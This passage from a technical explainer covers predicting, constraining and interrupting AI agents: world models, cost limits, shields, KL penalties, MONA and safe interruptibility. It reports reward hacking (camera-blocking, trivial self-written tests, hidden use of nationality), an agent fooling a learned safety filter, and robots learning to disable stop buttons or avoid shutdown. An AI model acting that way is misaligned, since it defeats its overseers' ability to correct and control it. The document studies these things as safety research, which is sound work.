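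The researchers could also watch the plans form. The agent seemed to extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one example, it first planned a short route for a box, then replaced that route with a longer one because the short one was impossible. Someone who knew the agent's goal would predict this switch when a route is blocked, and here the researchers could see the change in plan before the agent acted on it. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

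To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

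| Layer changed | Longer walk, probe's pattern | Longer walk, random pattern | Longer push, probe's pattern | Longer push, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone. Changing one layer was usually enough to make the agent take a route it would otherwise have avoided, whereas in the language model tests described in the previous section, changing a single layer at the probed points made no difference to the model's behaviour. The results for the random patterns varied widely, so the exact size of the advantage over them is uncertain, though there clearly was one.

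A failure to predict what an agent will do from its internal activity doesn't show that the agent has no plan. DRC's internal activity helped Chung and colleagues little, even though it seems to contain a readable plan. One likely reason is that their predictor had to learn how the agent stored its plan, while Bush and colleagues guessed the format and trained a probe for each part. Bush and colleagues had also trained their agent for ten times as many steps.

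DRC also makes the search easy because its network is laid out like the board, with a position for each square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan this way. To read a language-model agent's plans, someone would first have to guess how the agent represents them.

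### Four forecasts for one jammed lock

The methods can give different predictions for the same robot. Suppose the lock has just jammed and the planning robot from the section on adjustment hasn't detected this. It will take five steps to fetch the key and reach the door, spend three more trying the handle before it gives up, and then need 17 to go back and take the detour, so it will arrive after 25 steps.

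| Basis of the forecast | First five steps | Arrival in the room |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and a correct map | Along the detour (wrong) | After 12 steps (wrong) |
| The robot's current plan | To the key and the door (right) | After 7 steps (wrong) |
| A simulation in which the lock works | To the key and the door (right) | After 7 steps (wrong) |
| A simulation in which the lock is jammed | To the key and the door (right) | After 25 steps (right) |

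All four forecasts correctly predicted that the robot would end up in the room. The plan correctly predicted the robot's steps until the robot discovered its mistake, because the plan contained the same mistake. Only the simulation with the jammed lock also predicted what the robot did afterwards. The forecast from the goal got the first five steps wrong because it used the observer's map instead of the robot's. With the robot's map, it would have got those steps right but, like the plan, the arrival time wrong. To predict the whole trip from the goal, the observer would have to know what the robot believed about the door, that the lock was jammed, and how the robot changes its estimates after each failed try.

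### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Engineers could therefore predict the robot's behavior better if they knew what it expects its actions to do. If the robot plans explicitly, they can inspect its world model, which predicts the results of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that even an agent built without an explicit world model must have learned one implicitly if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

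The theorem concerns a goal-conditioned agent, which takes its goal as an input. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "fetch the key, then open the door", or a choice between such sequences. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

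$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent pairs of goals and seeing which one it pursues. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an easy-to-follow version. Suppose the lock opens on 72% of tries. The observer tells the robot that it will get nine tries and asks it to aim for either exactly six openings or exactly seven, using its first action to show which it has picked. Seven is slightly more likely (28% against 26%), so a competent robot picks seven. If offered seven or eight, it picks seven again, because the chance of eight is only 18%. A perfect robot would make both choices only if the lock opened on between 70% and 80% of tries. Without touching the lock, the observer takes the midpoint, 75%, as the estimate.

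More tries give a more precise estimate, so the error falls as $n$ grows. With $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 10%, Richens and colleagues' bound on the error is 0.24 for sequences of 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for sequences of 101. For $n = 1$ the formula gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues prove that none is possible in this case, because an agent that cares only about the result of its next action can perform perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

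Another test of the idea used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The extracted model was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved as the agents became competent at longer goals.

The assumptions matter for practical use. The agent must see the whole state, and the transition probabilities must not change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out a permanent off switch or a Sokoban box stuck in a corner. The observer must also be able to give the agent many different goals, which isn't possible with a robot that always heads for the same room. Such a robot may not need a general model.

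The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model approximates the real environment, so an observer who wants to find the agent's mistaken beliefs needs a different assumption. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

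### Agents that are competent only in parts

Few agents are equally good at everything, and small weaknesses compound over long tasks. If a robot did each stage of a 300-stage task 99% as well as possible and the losses multiplied, it would do the whole task only 5% as well as possible. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that for any suboptimal policy without memory, there is some sufficiently long goal on which it fails almost completely compared with the best policy. Such an agent therefore can't keep the same failure rate on goals of every length.

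Lu and colleagues instead examine one transition at a time, such as the lock opening when the robot turns the key. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 50%, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left[\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta P(1-P)\right]$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the two formulas give these limits:

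| Failure rate | Limit for an agent competent at all the goals | Limit for a single transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.092 |

The newer limit is much tighter when the agent rarely fails, and it requires competence only on the relevant goals. At a failure rate of 20%, the older limit is tighter in this example.

The method certifies a transition only after checking that the agent's choices agree with the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability from a simulator or earlier measurements. The tester can therefore use the method to find out where an agent's knowledge is sound, but not to explore an unfamiliar building through the robot.

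In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent took almost the shortest path to the key and door, but behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This result supports using the method to predict where plans will work. It isn't evidence that trained networks contain world models, because the researchers had built the agent to plan with one.

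Outside the certified transitions, the agent's choices may fit a false model of the environment as well as they fit the true one. If the robot keeps walking to a jammed door, it may believe the door opens, or it may know the door is jammed and plan badly. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs poorly, an observer can construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

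### What behaviour alone leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in changed conditions using only a record of its behaviour, without giving it new goals or looking inside it. Their assumptions are generous. They assume that the agent always takes the action its world model rates best, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. They also assume that the agent has learned exactly what each action leads to in the original conditions, and that the record is large enough for the observer to learn this too.

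Even then the forecast can fail. In one of their examples, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Originally, 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment A succeeds for 40% of all patients and B for 60%, so the system chooses B. Then a second drug gives every patient that reading, and the forecaster has to predict which treatment the system will choose.

In the record, patients who already had the reading and recovered made up 20% of all patients under A and 40% under B. The record doesn't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if the drug changed their reading, because they may differ in other ways. So the overall success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% under A, and from 40% to 100% under B. These ranges overlap, so either treatment could be better. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the record equally well. In one,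 A succeeds for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned.

An observer can predict the agent's choice when the new conditions were already common. Suppose the corridor to the door was empty on 90% of days, and the manager now keeps it empty every day. On 80% of all days, the corridor was empty and the door route would have succeeded. The equivalent figure for the detour is 60%. Keeping the corridor empty on the other 10% of days can add at most 10 points to either figure. The door route will therefore succeed at least 80% of the time and the detour at most 70%, so the observer can rule out the detour. If the corridor had been empty on only half the days, with figures of 45% and 30%, the ranges would be 45–95% and 30–80%, and the observer couldn't rule out either route.

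In these examples the observer knows exactly what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about its environment will be different, and the observer doesn't know how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. This applies to an operator who says only that "the new building has different doors".

Watching the agent in several environments, or knowing which factors in the environment affect each other, narrows the range. The range is wider under weaker assumptions. If the agent's beliefs match the record only approximately, the advantage of B over A in the medical example could be as low as −55 percentage points instead of −40. If the agent is pursuing something that tends to go with recovery, rather than recovery itself, the advantage could be as low as −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the recorded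 one, the record gives no useful limit. The observer therefore needs to run the tests in the previous section before making this kind of forecast.

These limits are compatible with the theorem about world models, which covers an agent that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changes to the environment also requires knowing what causes what. For example, a robot may have learned that a green light is on whenever the door is unlocked. This is enough to plan many trips through the building, whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light. Which one controls the other matters only when somebody replaces the bulb with one that is always green. A robot whose model has the light controlling the lock will then head for the door, and one with the opposite model will check the lock first. Their past behaviour could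 be identical, so to tell which model a robot has, the operator would have to change the bulb in a test building and watch what the robot does before moving it.

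## Limiting what the agent may do and correcting it

Because forecasts can fail, the designer also needs ways to limit and stop the robot. Better training, such as the minimax-regret method, makes a wrong goal less likely but doesn't rule one out. Limits can fail too, because an agent that can replace a blocked sub-goal can also find a way around a restriction, and what it does instead may be worse than what the restriction forbids.

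### A limit on average cost

The designer first has to decide whether to subtract harm from the reward or to limit it separately. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward after each step, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost of a run:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ is the expected cost. A limit can be easier to choose than a weight. For example, a hospital manager may know that two bumps per run are tolerable without knowing how many extra deliveries would make up for one bump.

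Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, with 4 bumps and a return of 10 per run, or slowly, with 1 bump and a return of 6. The limit is an average of 2 bumps per run. If the robot drives fast in a share $p$ of its runs, it averages $4p + (1-p)$ bumps per run, which reaches 2 when $p = 1/3$. Its average return is then $10/3 + 6 \times 2/3 = 7.33$, the highest that any mix of these two policies can achieve within the limit.

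The solution here is a random mixture of two non-random policies. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that constrained problems can require random policies. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that, for a problem about tracking several remote signals, the best policy is a mixture of at most two non-random ones.

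Training usually relies on the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent trains as usual on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for both policies, so we can leave it out. Driving fast then scores $10 - 4\lambda$ and driving slowly scores $6 - \lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 4/3$. Below that value the robot always drives fast, and above it the robot always drives slowly. The multiplier is also the return gained from allowing one more bump, so raising the limit to three bumps would raise the best average return by 4/3, to 8.67.

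The designer doesn't have to work out the price beforehand. After each run with cost $C$, the algorithm adjusts it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d))$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a fast run raises the penalty weight by 0.2 and a slow run lowers it by 0.1. Starting from a weight of zero, the robot drives fast and exceeds the limit on each of the first seven runs, after which the weight passes 4/3. The robot then settles into a cycle of one fast run and two slow ones. If an engineer froze the weight at any point in the cycle, the robot would always drive fast or always drive slowly.

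*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a base between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves achieves this, but no fixed reward weights for the three places reliably lead to it. If the weights are equal, every route earns the same reward. With other weights, at least one place gets too little time.

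Their remedy is to include the current multipliers in the state and keep updating them after training. They prove that the long-run costs then meet the limits, provided some policy can keep every cost strictly below its limit. The average return comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best, where $B$ is the largest possible gap between a cost and its limit. For the delivery robot, treating each run as one step, the shortfall is at most $0.1 \times 2^2/2 = 0.2$. However, the robot must still be able to measure bumps after deployment. Vamplew and Foale found the same requirement for agents that balance their scores within a run.

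The limit covers only the cost that the sensors record. If the bump sensor is on the front, a robot that reverses down the corridor has a recorded cost of zero, and training will favour reversing if it is fast enough. Even with a perfect sensor, a third of runs still have 4 bumps, because the limit applies to the average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of each run. Its method guarantees with high probability that every policy the agent tries during learning keeps its average cost within the limit, but a single run can still exceed it.

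### A limit in every run

If a bad run injures a patient, a good run doesn't make up for it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter requirement, that the agent stay within a set of safe states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. An agent that is safe on 99.9% of steps, independently each time, has only a 61% chance of completing 500 steps safely. For a 95% chance, its probability of failure at each step would have to be about one in 10,000.

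If the delivery robot must pick one speed for the whole run, a stricter limit lowers its return:

| Requirement | Share of fast runs | Average return | Average bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 bumps on average | 33% | 7.33 | 2 |
| At most 2 bumps in at least 90% of runs | 10% | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| At most 2 bumps in every run | 0% | 6 | 1 |

The loss disappears if the robot can change speed during a run. If return and bumps built up evenly, it could drive fast for the first third of every run and slowly for the rest, giving each run 2 bumps and a return of 7.33. Real bumps happen by chance, so the robot would have to count them and slow down as it approached the limit.

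Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents to keep violations within a budget in Craftax, a survival game. In one of their three tests, killing a harmless creature counted as a violation. Their method rates each run as a whole, giving almost full credit for the game score if violations stay within the budget and almost none if they exceed it. With a budget of one, a run that scores 34 with one kill is rated about 33, while a run with the same score and two kills is rated about −2. The agent sees its running totals, and its reward at each step is the change in the rating.

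The researchers compared this method with penalties that could end the run, a weighted sum of score and violations, and a Lagrangian limit. For a given average number of violations, all four reached about the same average score, but their individual runs differed. The table compares three agents with similar average scores.

| Method | Average score | Runs with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of runs |
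|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per run | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the first two rows is small, but it was much larger in a test that penalised cutting more than eight units of wood. In that test, the agent with a per-run budget had more than one violation in 10% of runs, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. Giving the weighted-sum agent the same running totals didn't produce the same improvement, so the advantage seems to come from the objective. The study used one game and three training runs per setting, and one training run in the wood test collapsed.

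A budget also permits some of the behavior it limits. The agent with a budget of one killed a creature in about half of its runs. A stricter version almost never killed, but its average score was 30.9. An agent without limits averaged 37.1 and killed in 95% of runs.

Sub-goal substitution can help an agent obey a limit, because an agent that is forbidden to kill for food can grow plants instead. It can also let an agent obey a rule while defeating its purpose. In the third test, killing a hostile creature counted as a violation only if the creature had been more than five squares away, so an agent could comply by walking closer before it attacked. The test didn't show whether agents would learn to do this, because even the agent without limits hardly ever attacked from a distance.

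### Shields that block actions

A shield is a program between the policy and the motors that checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks a rule. It can work from the first step of training because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

The shield has to check more than the robot's next position. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that are safe now from states where the agent will also remain safe later. Suppose the robot can reduce its speed by one at each step and then moves as many squares as its new speed. At speed 4, it travels $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ squares before stopping, even if it brakes at once. If only five squares separate it from a staircase, its present square is safe, but no action can keep it safe. At speed 3, it needs three squares and can still stop. The shield therefore has to limit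 the robot's speed before it gets that close, which requires an accurate model of the brakes.

Substitution is a problem for shields too. If a shield blocks only the locked door, the robot can take the detour, so the rule has to cover being in the room, however the robot got there. In *MONA* (named for a training method explained below), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that the real world usually offers many ways to do something, which makes a safe set of actions hard to define. They mention preventing a computer agent from fully deleting a file, but the agent could still replace the file's contents with a blank page.

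If the shield is a trained network, the agent may learn to fool it. In a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to produce inputs that made a trained filter let through actions it should have blocked.

Singh and colleagues also object that shielding does not make the agent itself safe. A robot that has always had a shield may propose driving onto the stairs every day without harm, but a robot running the same policy without a shield will fall. The designer can count the blocked proposals during training and penalise them. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a hard filter for rules that allow no exceptions and learned policies for the rest, but they present this only as a concept and report no tests.

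### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

If nobody can list the forbidden actions, the designer can start with a policy that behaves acceptably and penalise the agent for departing from it. For a language model, the reference is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new policy's probabilities with those of the reference $\pi_0$:

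$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(R_{t+1} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(A_t|S_t)}{\pi_0(A_t|S_t)}\right)\right]$$

For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty takes each action with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference robot cuts through a laboratory on 1% of its trips, and the shortcut is worth 0.22 more than the corridor.

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Trips through the laboratory |
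|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.02 | more than 99% |

The penalty therefore guarantees little unless the designer knows how much the agent stands to gain from the unwanted action. Farquhar and colleagues note that the right strength is especially hard to judge when the overseer can't detect the reward hacking. The penalty rules out an action at every strength only if the reference policy never takes that action, because the penalty for taking it would then be infinite. But a neural network usually gives every action some probability.

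The size of a departure from the reference is not a reliable measure of its danger. Always making the forbidden turn into the laboratory, which the reference makes 1% of the time, adds $\log 100 = 4.6$ to the divergence. Keeping to the left at twelve steps where the reference chooses left or right equally often is harmless, but it adds $12 \log 2 = 8.3$. A substitute plan made up of ordinary moves can therefore lead somewhere harmful with little penalty.

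Ghasemi and Crowley describe a version that penalises the squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of the reference policy. In a simple role-playing environment, a stronger penalty brought the agent's share of honest actions closer to the reference's. They warn that the result depends on both the choice of reference and the strength of the penalty. A reference that behaves well may be poor at the task, so a strong penalty can reduce performance.

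### Approving sub-goals

A hierarchy gives the designer another place to set limits. The designer can confine the agent to a fixed set of options, and a person can approve each choice before the agent acts on it. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could also correct an agent at this level, but they present this as a possibility, not an experimental result.

For the short route, the operator would approve two options, "fetch the key" and "go through the door", instead of seven moves. If the lock jammed, the robot would need approval again before taking the detour, so the operator would see every substitution the upper level made.

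The operator would not see substitutions inside an option. Hierarchy usefully lets the upper level use a skill without information about how it works, but the operator may then approve "go to the room" without knowing that the lower level cuts through the laboratory. An approval should therefore specify where the robot may go and how long it may take, as well as where it should end up.

Waiting for approval also affects which plan the robot prefers. If each approval takes $k$ steps, the short route, with two approvals, takes $7 + 2k$ steps, and the detour, with one, takes $12 + k$. The robot therefore prefers the detour when approval takes more than five steps. More generally, waiting gives it an incentive to choose large sub-goals that need few approvals, although these are harder for a person to judge. The designer can remove this incentive by leaving waiting time out of the discount.

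A fixed menu of options can also exclude the best policy. If a robot is blocked and its menu has no harmless alternative, it cannot continue, and the operator has to add an option or accept the failure.

### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

An agent may also learn a harmful plan whose individual steps all look acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking when the plan's high return depends on at least two of the steps. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes the training incentive for such plans.

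Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards. MONA credits it only with

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Training works as if the discount factor were zero, which would normally leave the robot with no reason to fetch the key. It fetches the key because the operator approves of doing so. Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA deliberately changes which policy is best.

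In the simplest of the three experiments, an agent on a small grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 at each step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one of the two boxes, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera earned no immediate reward, so it was worthwhile only because of later rewards. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not.

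In the second experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. It received reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and for a program that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of tests.

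In the third experiment, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. The MONA model achieved roughly the best score possible without that knowledge.

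Both methods received the same rewards at each step in these comparisons, so scoring individual steps is not enough if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The approval must also be a forecast made without observing the outcome. When the researchers scored each loan summary by letting a frozen model make the decision and checking the result, the hidden use of nationality returned.

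The drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can recognise. If the operator knows the detour but not the short route, a first step along the detour leaves 11 steps to go, while a first step towards the key appears to leave 13, because the operator expects the robot to turn back. The robot therefore learns the detour, for a value of 0.31 instead of 0.53. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how that expert would finish the task. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn something like AlphaGo's famous move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake.

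"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" (January 2025) advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, on the grounds that the risks were too limited to justify the loss of performance. Its evidence comes from small tasks, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. Another test, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because the collusion expected under ordinary training did not become stable.

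MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing the expected answers into the program. The designer has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and the agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good. The method doesn't rule out longer hacks either, because the agent might carry one out for some other reason.

As a result, the overseer decides which substitute sub-goals training encourages. If the lock jams and the operator keeps approving of fetching the key, further training will keep teaching the robot to fetch it. Later rewards don't reinforce a harmful substitute, but training also won't encourage a useful one until the operator recognises it.

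### Interrupting a learning agent

When the other limits fail, the operator has to be able to stop the robot. But stopping it can teach it to avoid being stopped. Suppose the operator stops the robot on half of its trips along the short route, and each stop ends the run without a reward. The route is then worth $0.5 \times 0.53 = 0.27$. If the robot can take two extra steps to disable the stop button, the route is worth $0.9^8 = 0.43$. Disabling the button gives the robot a higher value as long as it takes no more than six extra steps.

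*Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the agent need not have any representation of the button. Sub-goal substitution can occur with the operator as the obstacle, because the agent may lock a door or disable the operator while exploring and get longer runs and more reward as a result.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a less dramatic version of the problem. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time spent going in and out, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designer still wants it to go out, but the interruptions have changed the task it learns.

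Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, an interruption policy such as "stop" chooses the agent's action. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

Q-learning has this property, but Sarsa does not. Suppose "stop" is worth 0 and the operator forces it on half of the robot's visits to the corridor. Sarsa learns from forced actions as it does from random ones, so the value of the short route falls to 0.27 and the robot switches to the detour, worth 0.31. Q-learning uses the best available action in the corridor, which is still "go on", so the short route keeps its value of 0.53. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in its update with one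 drawn from the agent's own policy.

The result depends on how the robot records the interruption. If someone cuts the power while the robot is trying to go on, the data will show that "go on" led to no reward. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the corridor as well.

The proof also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't always succeed during learning. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the probability that the robot obeys a button press can be $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has visited the current state. After 100 visits, it would still ignore one press in ten. A different constant can reduce that share, but it also slows the exploration that the proof needs. An emergency stop that sometimes fails by design is hard to accept on a physical robot, and the guarantee applies only in the long run.

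Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out switching it off permanently. They prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible but left open whether policy-search methods could be. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Since developers commonly use policy gradients to train language models, the result for Q-learning gives little assurance about language-model agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends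 the problem to several agents learning together. If one robot learns to follow another, stopping the leader also changes what the follower learns.

Another way to make an agent indifferent to shutdown is to compensate it for the reward it loses, as Armstrong proposed in 2015. When the robot has just picked up the key, going on is worth 0.73. If it receives 0.73 for being stopped there, it has no reason to avoid or seek the interruption. If the designer overestimates the loss and gives it 0.8, the robot has a reason to get itself stopped, and if it receives only 0.6, it still has a reason to avoid the button. The right amount changes with the robot's position and prospects, so an error in its value estimates can again give it a reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

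*Parenting* (2019) avoids having to compensate the agent for shutdown by training it on a person's choices between short clips of behaviour. The test is a grid where one square has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the run, and a button removes this risk. An agent rewarded for reaching its goal quickly learns to press the button. An agent trained on clips loses no reward when a run ends early, and the method assumes that the person would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. This works only if the person recognises the avoidance. Pressing a purple button is easy to spot in a small grid, but a robot that starts taking a corridor the operator seldom visits may seem to have found another route.

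Indifference may also be the wrong aim when the operator plans the interruption. If the robot shuts down every night at 2:00, it should finish its deliveries or leave them somewhere safe beforehand. A robot that acts as if nobody will stop it may set out with a patient's medicine at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, because the robot has to take the shutdown into account without trying to prevent it.

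## Checking the agent during a long run

An operator who can stop the robot still has to notice when to stop it. Most of the tests described so far last a few dozen steps, while a language-model agent may work for hours or days. Over that time it can gradually depart from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift, without any single step looking wrong.

### Small failure rates over many steps

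Small risks of drift add up over a run, as small risks of an accident did in the previous section. If a robot keeps to its goal at each step with probability 0.999, it keeps to it throughout a 1,000-step run with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. For a second robot with a probability of 0.9999 per step, the result is 0.90. The two robots would pass a 20-step test 98% and 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly be used to distinguish them.

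Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to find how long a run can be before the chance of success falls to $s$, given a success rate of $p$ per step:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with a 0.999 chance of success at each step has about an even chance of completing 693 steps without a mistake. At 0.9999, that rises to 6,931 steps. This calculation assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects a mistake, but both assumptions are often false for real agents.

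An agent that corrects itself spends more time on its goal. Suppose the robot leaves its goal on one step in 1,000 and then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. Its chance of never leaving in 1,000 steps is still 37%, but late in the run it is on its goal 99% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm it can do in the ten or so steps before it returns.

An agent that builds on its own mistakes makes more of them. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 0.1% at each step, but rises to 1% for every step after the first mistake. Over 1,000 steps, the share of runs without a mistake stays at 37%, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to 4.3. Catching the first mistake early therefore helps prevent later ones.

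Sinha and colleagues found this kind of snowballing in language models. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same weakness.

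Models trained to reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes in the record. The Qwen3 reasoning models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Although these were arithmetic mistakes rather than changes of goal, they show how an agent's own record can mislead it.

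### Does the risk change as a run goes on?

If the risk of failure fell during a run, the operator could check less often later. Researchers have tried to find out whether it does by using success rates on tasks of different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. On that model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis suggested that the risk falls.

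*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't establish that the risk of failure falls during a run. Suppose half of the robot's buildings are easy, with a failure rate of 0.01% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1%. Across all buildings, 32% of runs fail in the first 100 steps, and 18% of the surviving runs fail in the next 100. The risk is constant in every building, but it seems to fall because the runs that last are more likely to be in easy buildings.

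Repeating each task can help show whether the risk of failure rises during a run. In these buildings, the chance that two separate 100-step runs in the same building both succeed is 56%, the same as for a single 200-step run. If the risk rose during a run, the 200-step run would do worse than the pair. Zhao applied this idea to records published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. For the five frontier models in an older release of the data, the results are evidence against a risk that falls or stays constant, provided several untested assumptions hold. In a newer release, the answer depends on how the human times were obtained. Zhao also notes that the pattern could arise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty, and that researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

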